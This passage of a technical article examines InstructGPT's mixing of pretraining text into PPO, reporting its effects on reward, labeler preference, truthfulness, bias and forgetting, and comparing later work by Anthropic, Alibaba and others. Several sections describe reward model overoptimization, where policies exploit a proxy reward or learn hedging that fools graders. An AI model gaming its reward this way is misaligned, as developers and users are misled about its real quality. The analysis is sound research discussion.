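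The two methods differed more when the original pretraining data was unavailable. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a 1B Llama model to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and used another model's pretraining data as a substitute. The KL penalty still prevented almost all of the forgetting. Next-token training on the substitute data caused more forgetting than no protection, possibly because it taught the model to imitate unfamiliar text instead of preserving its own predictions. OpenAI avoided this problem because it had GPT-3's original pretraining data.

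## What it cost in reward, labeler preference and truthfulness

The pretraining term pulls the policy back toward GPT-3, which repairs damage from reinforcement learning but can also undo some of its improvements. In InstructGPT, the term lowered the reward model's scores a little and didn't change labelers' preferences much. It reduced truthfulness more. On a benchmark of common misconceptions, PPO-ptx models usually gave fewer true and informative answers than plain PPO models, and the smallest one lost most of the improvement that plain PPO had made over GPT-3.

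### The fall in reward

Ouyang and colleagues call the drop in validation reward minimal when γ is well chosen, but they show it only in a graph and don't state its size.

The scale of the reward lets us convert a drop in reward into a predicted labeler preference. If PPO-ptx answers scored 0.1 lower than plain PPO answers, the reward model would predict that labelers prefer the plain PPO answer 52.5% of the time. A drop of 0.5 would raise that to 62%.

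Those predictions can be wrong, especially for a policy that has trained hard against the reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this problem in InstructGPT's own setting. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they let OpenAI's 6B reward model play the part of the labelers. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then trained policies to score well on the smaller models. The smaller model's score kept rising during training, while the 6B model's score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the 6B model's score followed the formula

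$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$$

where π_init is the policy before reinforcement learning, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the smaller reward model. The curve peaks at *d* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1). With invented values of *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.25, the peak is a gain of about 1.0 at a divergence of 16 nats. By 121 nats the whole gain has disappeared, even though the score that the policy is training on looks better than ever.

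If OpenAI's plain PPO policy had already passed such a peak, limiting how far it moved would have lowered its reward but improved its answers. If it had not, some of the lost reward was a real loss of quality. Ouyang and colleagues do not report how far their final policies moved, so either is possible. The experiment also compares one reward model with another, so the peak for human judges could be somewhere else.

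Even before the peak, a gain in reward overstates the gain in quality. Gao and colleagues analyze a simple case in which the score is true quality plus independent random error. The share of any change in score that reflects quality is then the variance of quality divided by the total variance. If the error has a third as much variance as quality does, three quarters of any rise or fall in the score reflects a change in quality.

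How far a policy can usefully move also depends on the amount of human feedback behind the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons in the reward model's training data and *K* is the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. The law fit their experiments closely, with a 70B reward model standing in for people. OpenAI's 33,000 ranked prompts yielded 6 to 36 pairs each, or between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, and the natural logarithm of *M* is therefore between 12 and 14. Moving the policy much more than that many nats would bring little further benefit and might do harm. This is only a rough guide, since the theory treats the rewards of different answers as independent and OpenAI's pairs overlapped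 heavily.

OpenAI told labelers to prioritize helpfulness when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness when they evaluated the finished models. The reward model learned the earlier priorities, so a policy could lose reward without doing worse by the standards of the final evaluation.

The reward is still informative. When OpenAI chose its SFT models, it found that the reward model's scores predicted human preferences better than the loss on held-out demonstrations did. Newer reward models are also imperfect. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports 71.0% to 81.2% agreement with human judgment for three of its models, compared with about 72% for OpenAI's in 2022, though on different data. *RewardBench 2* (2025) says that the reward model with the best benchmark score will not necessarily train the best policy, and that a reward model should come from the same family as the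 policy. OpenAI's setup met that condition, since both were GPT-3 models.

### What labelers could detect

Human comparisons are a better test of whether the lost reward mattered. OpenAI took prompts from customers whose data it had not used in training, and labelers compared each model's answers with those of the 175B SFT model, chosen as the baseline because its performance was near the middle of the group. Ouyang and colleagues report that adding pretraining text did not change labeler preference much.

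The labelers who made these comparisons included some who had produced training data and a held-out group who had produced none and had not taken OpenAI's screening test. The two groups ranked the models similarly, so the results do not depend on the tastes of the people whose preferences trained the reward model. Held-out labelers agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, slightly more often than the training labelers, who agreed 72.6% of the time.

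The experiment could have missed a small difference. Ouyang and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals, and two of their headline results are 85 ± 3% and 71 ± 4%. Intervals of that width imply roughly 500 independent comparisons each. If the comparisons with the SFT baseline were about as numerous, a preference rate near 70% was uncertain by 4 percentage points either way, and the difference between two such rates by nearly 6. A true difference of 3 points would probably have gone unnoticed. (Both variants answered the same prompts, which may have reduced the uncertainty somewhat.)

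A fall in the preference rate from 70% to 64% corresponds to a difference of about 0.27 in reward. If the pretraining term had lowered reward by 0.1 or 0.2, labelers might have slightly preferred plain PPO without the experiment showing it. Ouyang and colleagues do not report a direct comparison of the two variants, which would have been more sensitive. With 500 comparisons, a 54.4% preference for one variant would have ruled out a tie, and that corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.18.

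The Likert scores, which hardly changed with γ, have a similar weakness. Labelers scored each answer from 1 to 7 before ranking the answers to a prompt, and people use such scales inconsistently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that identical content in one collection of human ratings had received scores across the entire scale. The paper suggests that people may have no real preference about routine answers, and that the order of the answers and each person's use of the scale add noise. OpenAI's labelers still gave clearly lower scores when the KL penalty was far too strong or absent, so a badly chosen γ would probably have lowered the scores noticeably too.

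OpenAI also tested the models on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, which usually set up text for the model to continue rather than give an instruction. The overall results were similar, but Ouyang and colleagues note that the PPO-ptx models did slightly worse at larger sizes. This is a little surprising, because training on ordinary text should help most with prompts of this kind, and they offer no explanation.

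OpenAI wrote in its announcement that the mix "roughly maintains performance on safety and human preferences". That is a fair summary of the evidence on preferences. The statement describes the research models, but customers used updated versions trained on the same human feedback by a slightly different method.

### Stability and the choice of learning rate

Adding pretraining text made training less sensitive to the learning rate, so a developer can get a usable model without choosing the rate as precisely. The published values suggest that OpenAI tried seven evenly spaced rates on its 1.3B and 6B models, and that plain PPO diverged at the three highest.

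The pretraining gradient may make up part of each update, leaving a smaller share for the reward gradient. A PPO-ptx run would then gain reward more slowly than a plain PPO run with the same learning rate, which could explain some of the lost reward as well as the stability. But OpenAI found no benefit from training the 1.3B PPO-ptx model for longer, so slow progress is probably not the whole explanation.

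The same sensitivity complicates the comparison between the variants, because OpenAI picked its final checkpoints by Likert score and the two may have used different learning rates. This is a sensible way to compare the best model each method can produce, but it does not isolate the effect of adding pretraining text. It could also hide a difference in human ratings between variants trained at the same rate.

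Having more usable learning rates also gives PPO-ptx slightly more chances to score well by luck. This should not affect the 175B models, for which OpenAI tried the same two low rates with both methods. The more serious limitation is that OpenAI selected models by Likert score alone, which would not necessarily favor the most truthful one.

### Truthfulness

TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote its 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and politics. Some people answer them wrongly because of a false belief, such as that coughing can effectively stop a heart attack. A model trained to imitate human writing can learn such beliefs from it. The best model Lin and colleagues tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people.

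OpenAI used three prompts. The "QA" prompt contains six example questions with answers. The "instruction" prompt replaces the examples with directions to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless the model is completely certain. The last prompt combines the instruction with the examples. The table shows the percentage of answers that an automatic grader judged both true and informative.

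| Prompt | Size | GPT-3 | Plain PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA | 1.3B | 19.3 | 52.4 | 28.5 |
| QA | 6B | 18.6 | 57.4 | 46.4 |
| QA | 175B | 25.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |
| Instruction | 1.3B | 21.2 | 55.9 | 33.9 |
| Instruction | 6B | 21.2 | 18.7 | 35.0 |
| Instruction | 175B | 22.6 | 38.2 | 49.4 |
| QA and instruction | 1.3B | 21.8 | 78.9 | 24.2 |
| QA and instruction | 6B | 26.7 | 70.4 | 39.9 |
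| QA and instruction | 175B | 24.2 | 58.8 | 31.5 |

With the QA prompt, PPO-ptx scored 24 points lower than plain PPO at 1.3B, 11 lower at 6B and 6 lower at 175B. Chance variation in the questions could account for about 4 points, so even the 6-point difference is probably real. PPO-ptx lost 72% of plain PPO's improvement over GPT-3 at 1.3B, but only 13% at 175B.

With the combined prompt, the 175B model's score fell from 58.8% to 31.5%, losing 79% of the improvement, even though the figures above suggest that the drop shrinks in larger models.

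With the instruction prompt, however, PPO-ptx scored higher than plain PPO at 6B and 175B. The grader also recorded how many answers were true, whether or not they were informative, and these figures explain the reversal. A refusal to comment counts as true but uninformative.

| Model, instruction prompt | True and informative | True but uninformative | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6B plain PPO | 18.7% | 74.1% | 7.2% |
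| 6B PPO-ptx | 35.0% | 38.3% | 26.7% |
| 175B plain PPO | 38.2% | 49.7% | 12.1% |
| 175B PPO-ptx | 49.4% | 32.1% | 18.5% |

The PPO-ptx models declined to answer less often than the plain PPO models, so they gave more answers that were both true and informative. They also gave more false answers, nearly four times as many at 6B. That may be acceptable for trivia, but someone asking about a heart attack would be better off with no answer. Plain PPO gave a higher percentage of true answers with all three prompts and at all three sizes.

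### How far to trust the automatic grader

These scores come from graders, which are GPT-3 models fine-tuned with Lin and colleagues' method to predict human ratings. The graders scored InstructGPT too highly, and Evans, Lin and Hilton, who created the benchmark, explained the likely reasons in a 2022 post. The graders had matched human ratings of truthfulness about 90% of the time on earlier families of models, but InstructGPT wrote long answers full of caveats. Caveats tended to accompany true answers in the graders' training data, and a long answer usually mentions something concrete that makes it look informative.

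For example, when asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the 175B PPO-ptx model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, and listed factors such as the size and density of the cannonball. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned to favor such hedging because they told labelers to reward epistemic humility. Evans and colleagues count such an answer as false if the factors it lists don't make the question hard to answer.

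When Evans and colleagues had people rate a random subset of InstructGPT's answers, the scores were lower than OpenAI's first published figures. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic metrics overstated the gains of their "PPO models", a phrase they often use for both variants, so the error may affect both. The gap between the variants is about right if the metrics overstated both scores equally, but too large if plain PPO hedged more, as its higher rate of uninformative answers under the instruction prompt suggests.

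Human ratings support at least part of the automatic grader's finding that the pretraining term reduced truthfulness. They showed small but significant improvements over GPT-3 for OpenAI's PPO models in general, except for the 1.3B PPO-ptx model, which did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. The automatic grader had incorrectly scored that model above GPT-3 on all three prompts, but it correctly showed that the pretraining term made the smallest model less truthful. The published text gives no human scores that would establish the size of the gap between PPO and PPO-ptx at 6B or 175B.

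OpenAI's claims about truthfulness also became more modest. An earlier version of the paper said that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, while the conference version says only "more often". Results were more favorable in another human evaluation, which used tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, such as summarization. InstructGPT made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This evaluation measures faithfulness to a supplied text, which is a different skill from resisting popular myths.

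The pretraining term might reduce truthfulness because GPT-3's training data contains misconceptions, and the term makes the model more likely to reproduce them. It might also do so by weakening the influence of the reward, in which case removing the misconceptions would not help much. Training one model with the original pretraining text and another with the misconceptions removed would distinguish these explanations, but OpenAI published no such experiment.

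### Bias and toxicity

OpenAI measured bias with pairs of sentences that differ in who they describe. In one Winogender pair, a mechanic tells a customer that "he" or "she" has finished a repair. CrowS-Pairs works similarly with a wider range of groups. OpenAI calculated the model's relative probability, *p*, of producing the first sentence rather than the second, and then the entropy in bits:

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

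Entropy ranges from 0, when the model is certain of one sentence, to 1, when it has no preference. By this measure, lower entropy means more bias.

To measure toxicity, OpenAI gave the models the beginnings of 5,000 sentences and scored their continuations with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity detector. It did this with no instruction, with an instruction to be respectful, and with one to be as biased and offensive as possible. Each group of three numbers below is for the 1.3B, 6B and 175B models, in that order.

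| Measure | GPT-3 | Plain PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winogender entropy, no instruction | 0.750 / 0.721 / 0.735 | 0.698 / 0.587 / 0.618 | 0.760 / 0.719 / 0.737 |
| CrowS-Pairs entropy, no instruction | 0.448 / 0.430 / 0.410 | 0.355 / 0.361 / 0.326 | 0.448 / 0.434 / 0.413 |
| Toxicity, no instruction | 0.228 / 0.229 / 0.231 | 0.213 / 0.214 / 0.228 | 0.228 / 0.227 / 0.234 |
| Toxicity, told to be respectful | 0.211 / 0.232 / 0.233 | 0.198 / 0.176 / 0.205 | 0.179 / 0.204 / 0.196 |
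| Toxicity, told to be offensive | 0.250 / 0.261 / 0.285 | 0.254 / 0.382 / 0.427 | 0.263 / 0.512 / 0.400 |

Without an instruction, the PPO-ptx models returned almost exactly to GPT-3's level on all three measures. This is unsurprising, because the pretraining term trains a model to do something very close to reproducing GPT-3's predictions on ordinary sentences.

For bias, PPO-ptx's return to GPT-3's level looks like an improvement over plain PPO. Plain PPO's Winogender entropy at 175B is 0.618, which is what a model would get if it consistently split its probability 85 to 15 between the two sentences. PPO-ptx's 0.737 corresponds to about 79 to 21. But entropy doesn't measure which sentence the model favors, so a model that always called the mechanic "she" would look as biased as one that always said "he". Ouyang and colleagues suggest that their instruction-tuned models may just be more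 certain of their outputs, stereotypical or not.

PPO-ptx also did not fully restore GPT-3's CrowS-Pairs entropy when the prompt contained an instruction. With an instruction to be respectful, the 175B PPO-ptx model had an entropy of 0.243, lower than plain PPO's 0.270 and well below GPT-3's 0.362.

Adding pretraining text had no consistent effect on toxicity. When OpenAI told the models to be offensive, toxicity rose from 0.382 to 0.512 at 6B but fell from 0.427 to 0.400 at 175B. With the respectful instruction, it rose at 6B and fell at the other two sizes. At 6B and 175B, plain PPO and PPO-ptx were both far more toxic than GPT-3 when told to be offensive, probably more because of their ability to follow instructions than because of the pretraining text. Human ratings can't be used to compare the two variants, because OpenAI collected them for GPT-3, the SFT model and PPO-ptx but not for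 plain PPO.

### Filtering the pretraining text

Ouyang and colleagues warn that mixing in pretraining data may make undesirable behaviors more likely on some tasks if the data contains them. They propose filtering toxic content out of the data or adding synthetic instructions to it. The TruthfulQA results fit the warning better than the toxicity results do.

Filtering the pretraining text mixed into reinforcement learning would take much less work than filtering everything GPT-3 was trained on, since reinforcement learning used only about 1.4% as much text. The InstructGPT paper cites a method that removes a document if a language model given that document as input becomes likely to produce harmful phrases researchers chose in advance. Models trained on the remaining text generated less harmful output but were slightly worse at predicting text. The paper also cites evidence that reducing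 toxicity can make a model less able to handle text from under-represented groups. Because PPO-ptx is meant to preserve a model's general abilities, a developer would have to check that the filter did not remove text that some of those abilities depend on.

A toxicity filter would also do little to improve truthfulness. A web page that recommends coughing to treat a heart attack is not offensive, so it would stay in the pretraining data. Removing it would take a filter that detects false claims, which is much harder to build.

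## What later experiments with the pretraining term found

Later tests mostly support OpenAI's finding that the pretraining term protects abilities, but they contain few numbers. Two Chinese teams used the term with PPO and reported that it helped. In another experiment, averaging a model's weights from before and after alignment protected more abilities than pretraining text did, though the experiment may have used too little text. Anthropic trained models of up to 52 billion parameters without the term, and its larger models improved on most benchmarks.

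It is unclear whether OpenAI went on to use the pretraining term in the models it deployed. Its 2022 announcement presents mixing in pretraining text as the remedy for the alignment tax, but a footnote says only that the deployed models used a "similar but slightly different training method", which OpenAI promised to describe in a forthcoming publication.

### PPO-ptx in two Chinese model families

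Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with OpenAI's combined objective in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They started from OpenChineseLLaMA, a version of Meta's LLaMA further pretrained on Chinese text, and fine-tuned it on a million instructions and conversations. They then ran PPO on 20,000 prompts about helpfulness and 8,000 about harmlessness.

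They tested for lost abilities with C-Eval, a set of about 13,000 multiple-choice questions in Chinese on 52 subjects, using few-shot prompts. PPO lowered the model's score, and adding pretraining text made the decline smaller. Their discussion doesn't include the size of either effect or the value of the pretraining coefficient. The comparison is also a little unclear, because they list a pretraining loss as part of PPO-max, their recommended version of PPO, but the C-Eval chart has separate bars for PPO-max and PPO-ptx. Presumably they left the loss out of PPO-max for this test.

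The result is still useful because C-Eval is multiple choice, so wordy answers are less likely to explain a drop here than in OpenAI's results on DROP and SQuADv2.

Zheng and colleagues also report that PPO with a KL weight of 0.05 improved answers while the policy's divergence from its starting model stayed close to zero. They may have used a model from a different run for the C-Eval test. If that model's divergence was also close to zero, it lost exam performance while barely changing by the measure that the KL penalty uses, which would fit OpenAI's finding that this penalty can miss damage elsewhere.

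Alibaba also used the term when it trained its first Qwen chat models with PPO. In the *Qwen Technical Report*, Bai, Bai and colleagues (2023) set the KL weight at 0.04, twice OpenAI's value. They found that this penalty was enough to prevent losses on benchmarks other than code and math, including tests of common sense and reading comprehension. OpenAI had found a KL penalty inadequate for preventing losses on reading comprehension.

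The Qwen team limits its finding to "this specific reward model", and a different reward model could well push a policy toward more damaging changes. The base model may matter too. Alibaba had included high-quality instruction data in Qwen's pretraining, so Qwen probably had to change less than GPT-3 did to learn to answer users.

The team's other findings agree with OpenAI's. The pretraining term worked only with much more pretraining data than PPO data. Too large a coefficient hindered learning from the reward model, and too small a coefficient did little to reduce the alignment tax. The report gives no values or scores for these findings, but it does show that a second developer, with a different model and reward, found the same trade-off.

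### Replay against weight averaging

Researchers who study how models learn one task after another call the reuse of old training data "experience replay". PPO-ptx is a form of replay in which the old data is pretraining text. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, compared replay with a method that needs no old data at all. (They are a different team from the creators of TruthfulQA.)

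The researchers used OpenLLaMA-3B, partly because its pretraining data is public. They first fine-tuned it on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and then aligned it using Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. For most experiments, they used rejection sampling instead of PPO. In each round, the model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model selected the best answer to each prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those answers.

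As the reward rose, scores fell steadily on reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP) and French-to-English translation. Scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell. OpenAI had also used these reading and translation tests, so the two comparisons largely overlap.

Weight averaging starts after alignment is finished. If θ₀ stands for the model's parameters before alignment and θ for its parameters afterward, the averaged model is

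$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

A parameter that was 0.50 before alignment and 0.60 afterward becomes 0.55 at α = 0.5. Setting α to 0 gives the model from before alignment, and setting it to 1 gives the aligned model. A developer can try many values of α without further training by doing little more than testing each one, whereas trying another pretraining coefficient takes another training run.

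A mixture of the two networks can work because θ is a fine-tuned copy of θ₀. The two are usually close together, and a model between them can keep most of what each does well. Suppose old abilities are at their best at θ₀, the reward is highest at θ, and each falls with the square of the distance from its best point. The model halfway between would then have a quarter of θ's forgetting and keep three quarters of its gain in reward.

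Lin and colleagues offer another explanation. The two models may rely on partly different features of the input, and an averaged model can use both sets, so it fails less often when any one feature is misleading. Their theory predicts that averaging works best in the layers where the old and new tasks have the most in common, which they expect to be the early ones. Averaging only the first 8 of OpenLLaMA's 26 layers did improve both the reward and the benchmark scores.

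In the replay experiment, they mixed in 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 tokens of pretraining text for every token of alignment data. They then plotted benchmark scores against reward for replay and for averaging, since a method can always reduce forgetting by giving up reward. Replay did better on reading comprehension, but averaging did better on common-sense questions and translation.

They also tried a KL penalty with PPO, using weights of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. A larger penalty reduced forgetting somewhat, but averaging gave a much better trade-off, consistent with OpenAI's doubts about relying on the penalty. They could not test a weight as low as OpenAI's 0.02, because below 0.05 their PPO runs collapsed before reaching their highest reward.

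### Whether replay got a fair test

The experiment differed from PPO-ptx in ways that may have put replay at a disadvantage. Lin and colleagues ran rejection sampling until the reward leveled off, collected the winning answers, and then fine-tuned the starting model on those answers and the pretraining text together, rather than combining replay with PPO. All of this training was supervised, and supervised and reinforcement learning can cause quite different amounts of forgetting.

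Lin and colleagues also used much less pretraining text than OpenAI. OpenAI had found four pretraining examples per episode too few and used eight. Lin and colleagues' highest ratio was four, but they counted tokens rather than examples, so the difference was larger than eight to four. OpenAI's pretraining examples could be 2,048 tokens long, while its prompts averaged 166. If its answers were about as long as its prompts, OpenAI used roughly 50 tokens of pretraining text for every token of prompt or answer.

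Lin and colleagues could not compensate with a larger coefficient because they controlled the weight of replay only through the amount of text. Their results therefore do not show how replay would have performed at the setting that OpenAI found worked best.

They attribute the result to the small share of the pretraining data they replayed. Their alignment data had 400 million tokens, so the highest replay ratio added 1.6 billion tokens from a pretraining set of 1.2 trillion. That is 0.13%, although the paper gives the share as about 0.01% in one place and 0.03% in another. OpenAI replayed about 1.4% of its pretraining data, a share at least ten times as large.

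The share probably matters less than the number of relevant examples. Suppose that one pretraining text in 10,000 has a French passage next to its English translation. At 2,048 tokens per text, 1.6 billion tokens would include about 80 such passages, and OpenAI's two million texts would include about 200. Both numbers are small, which may be why translation recovered only partly in InstructGPT and why replay did badly on translation here. Ordinary prose gives a model much more practice at following a passage, and replay did best on reading comprehension in this experiment.

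This does not explain the common-sense results. In InstructGPT, the pretraining term helped most on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, whereas in OpenLLaMA, replay did worse than averaging on common-sense questions. However, Lin and colleagues used different tests: ARC (school science), RACE (exam passages) and PIQA (everyday physical tasks).

Averaging mixes the aligned model with the fine-tuned model that alignment started from, so it offers no obvious way to recover what was lost in the earlier fine-tuning. Training on pretraining text could in principle recover some of that as well.

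Averaging also depends on the two models being close together. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) averaged the weights of three 7B models with those of their base models. Even a small share of the base model's weights made two of them worse, one built for programming and the other for step-by-step reasoning. The third improved slightly overall but still showed moderate forgetting. The researchers suspect that the weights had moved too far during training.

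Lin and colleagues got better results with a refined version that used a separate α for each third of the network. They applied it to Zephyr-7B-β, a chat model trained directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model.

| Zephyr-7B-β | Original | Averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4, judged by GPT-4 | 8.10% | 9.32% |
| Reading comprehension (F1) | 37.47 | 38.93 |
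| Common sense (accuracy) | 66.34 | 66.55 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 36.55 | 37.23 |

Averaging improved every score a little, and the judge's preference didn't fall. The researchers used α = 0.2, which they recommend in general because it reduced forgetting without hurting alignment. Under their formula, α = 0.2 moves the model only a fifth of the way from the old model to the aligned one, so it would be surprising if it kept all the benefit of alignment. They may have measured α from the other end in these tests, so anyone copying the value should try both 0.2 and 0.8.

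### Anthropic's models without the term

A month after the InstructGPT paper, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) reached a very different conclusion from OpenAI's in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained Anthropic models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, using PPO without mixing in pretraining text. They wrote that the answer to whether alignment training would compromise capabilities seemed, for large models, to be "an almost-categorical no".

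They averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks. The smaller models had what the paper calls severe alignment taxes. The 13B and 52B models improved on zero-shot tests and stayed level on few-shot ones. These two models beat their base versions on every benchmark except TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge.

The same pattern appeared in programming. Bai and colleagues took models already fine-tuned on Python code and trained them on human feedback that contained hardly any code. The small models became worse at writing short Python functions and the large ones became better. The gain was modest, and giving the original 52B code model a helpful prompt worked slightly better.

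Alibaba's published scores also suggest that small models lose more. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each Qwen chat model's score and its base model's, with the same number of solved examples in the prompts.

| Benchmark | 1.8B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in English) | −0.7 | −1.2 | +0.2 |
| C-Eval (exam questions in Chinese) | −4.4 | −4.2 | −0.4 |
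| GSM8K (school math) | −1.7 | +2.4 | −2.0 |
| HumanEval (Python programming) | −2.5 | +7.3 | +11.6 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | −3.2 | +1.7 | +5.3 |

The smallest model's scores fell on all five benchmarks, while the largest model's rose on three and fell only a little on the others. These changes cannot be attributed to the pretraining term, because the *Qwen Technical Report* does not make clear whether the chat models in its table had gone through PPO or only supervised fine-tuning.

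### Why OpenAI's largest model lost more

Model size cannot explain why the two companies got different results. OpenAI's 175B model was more than three times as large as Anthropic's largest, and plain PPO lowered its SQuADv2 score more than it lowered the scores of OpenAI's smaller models. But the experiments differed in many other ways.

| | OpenAI, plain PPO | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Largest policy | 175B | 52B |
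| Starting model | Fine-tuned on labelers' answers | Trained to imitate its own prompted behavior |
| Reinforcement learning prompts | About 31,000, from customers | 137,000 from crowdworkers and 369,000 from a model |
| Reward model for the largest policy | 6B | 52B |
| KL weight | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Main benchmarks | Reading, translation, HellaSwag | Mostly multiple choice |

The benchmarks are probably the most important difference. Of the four on which OpenAI reported losses, Anthropic used only HellaSwag. OpenAI's biggest losses were on tests where the model had to write an answer, while most of Anthropic's tests had it choose one. Anthropic's one exception, TriviaQA, normally requires a written answer. OpenAI's results partly fit this pattern, since plain PPO raised its 175B model's zero-shot score by 14 points on RTE, a yes-or-no test.

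The HellaSwag results are harder to explain, because both companies used that benchmark and plain PPO lowered OpenAI's score by 3 to 4 points. The format of the questions may have made a difference. Anthropic listed the possible answers in its multiple-choice prompts, a format that Bai and colleagues found tended to help large models and hurt small ones. OpenAI instead compared the probabilities its model gave to the possible endings.

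Reinforcement learning can distort such probabilities without making a model worse at answering questions. Bai and colleagues noticed this when they tested for gender bias. Their trained models were less than a tenth as likely as the originals to complete a sentence like "The CEO was a" with a gendered word, so the test compared very small and noisy probabilities. They warn that rigidly formatted tests may not suit models trained this way. If that is what happened to OpenAI's HellaSwag scores, the pretraining term helped by making the model's probabilities for ordinary text reliable again.

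The KL penalty did not protect Anthropic's models. Anthropic gave it a weight of 0.001, and the models' divergence from the starting model was typically below 100 nats, so the penalty usually subtracted less than 0.1 from the reward. At OpenAI's weight, the same divergence would have subtracted up to 2. Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

The reward model is a more plausible cause. Bai and colleagues found that larger reward models were harder for a policy to exploit, and that policies trained against small ones eventually scored badly when judged by the 52B one. OpenAI trained its 175B policy against a reward model about one twenty-ninth its size. The policy may have over-optimized that reward and damaged its other abilities, though this is a guess.

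Anthropic also had far more prompts. OpenAI trained its policy on each prompt about eight times, which could have encouraged narrower behavior than training on half a million different prompts would.

The starting models probably mattered less. Anthropic began with context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if its prompt contained a set of sample conversations. Askell and colleagues had found that this lowered scores only slightly on a word-prediction test. OpenAI's supervised fine-tuning seems to change the model more, but it does not seem to have caused the 1.3B model's losses in reading comprehension.

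Anthropic's result for small models may also reflect its feedback data, not just model size. Nearly all of the human feedback compared answers written by 52B models, so the reward models that scored the small models' answers had been trained on few answers like them. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this and report that the small models were harder to train stably.

Testing Anthropic's 52B model on SQuADv2, DROP and translation would have shown how much of the disagreement came from the benchmarks. Anthropic's results show that a large model can go through PPO without a general loss of ability, but not that OpenAI's model would have kept its reading and translation scores without the pretraining term.

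### Forgetting in recent models

In the broadest recent measurement, Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 models with the versions they were trained from. They used 12 public benchmarks, divided into about 100 parts. Most of the models belong to or derive from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families.

They did not rely on average scores, because a model can forget some facts while learning others. Instead, they counted the questions that a model answered correctly before a stage of training and incorrectly afterward. They then subtracted the share that lucky guesses would explain:

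$$F_{\text{true}} = F - \frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}})$$

Here *F* is the share of questions that went from right to wrong, *k* is the number of options per question, and *a* is the model's accuracy. Negative results count as zero. Suppose a model gets 70% of four-option questions right both before and after training, but 12% of the questions go from right to wrong and another 12% go from wrong to right. Guessing accounts for 0.1 × 0.3, or 3% of the questions, so forgetting is 9%.

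InstructGPT's published scores could hide changes of this kind. The 175B PPO-ptx model matched GPT-3 on few-shot SQuADv2, but it may have answered different questions correctly, with gains on some offsetting losses on others.

Harmon and colleagues call forgetting low if it is below 10% and moderate if it is between 10% and 20%. They found the following:

- Teaching a base model to follow instructions caused low to moderate forgetting, with more on questions about culture and general knowledge. Many math questions went from wrong to right.
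- Training a base model to reason step by step, by supervised or reinforcement learning, caused a similar amount of forgetting and larger gains.
- Training a model that already followed instructions on a small set of reasoning examples caused little forgetting. With large sets, the results varied and no single factor explained them.

Larger models generally forgot less, which agrees with Anthropic's results and with the 2025 experiments in which GRPO caused little forgetting. Harmon and colleagues cite an exception, *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs During Continual Fine-tuning* (2025), in which larger models forgot more and MMLU scores fell by about 10%.

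That study belongs to research on continual learning, which typically trains a model on a series of separate tasks. Harmon and colleagues list ten earlier papers, rating seven as reporting high forgetting and the OpenLLaMA experiments as medium. They found less forgetting in their own tests because they used models trained for general use, often on a broad mix of data. Models with narrow training did worse, such as the OpenCodeReasoner models, which specialize in programming and showed consistently high forgetting.

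Some of this forgetting was a change in how the models answered, similar to the wordiness that lowered InstructGPT's F1 scores. The programming models sometimes put an answer inside Python code, or gave a number instead of the required letter. Harmon and colleagues used another model as a judge to account for this, and they stress that a wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean the model has lost the knowledge.

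Random sampling could also inflate the figures. The models did not always output their most probable token, so the same model could answer a question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. A model that answers a question correctly 90% of the time has a 9% chance of going from right to wrong between two attempts, even with no training in between. The correction for guessing among options removes only part of this effect, so the researchers recommend averaging over several runs.

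The problem that PPO-ptx addressed therefore still exists, but in ordinary training of general-purpose models it now usually consists of scattered losses of knowledge, often outweighed by gains in math and logic. InstructGPT's 18-point drop on SQuADv2 was much larger and more one-sided. The comparison is loose because Harmon and colleagues mostly measured knowledge and reasoning and did not repeat OpenAI's translation test.

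Their study also doesn't show what would happen to a model of GPT-3's size, since the models they discuss by name have at most 32 billion parameters. Larger models tended to forget less, which is encouraging, but OpenAI's 175B model didn't follow that trend on SQuADv2.

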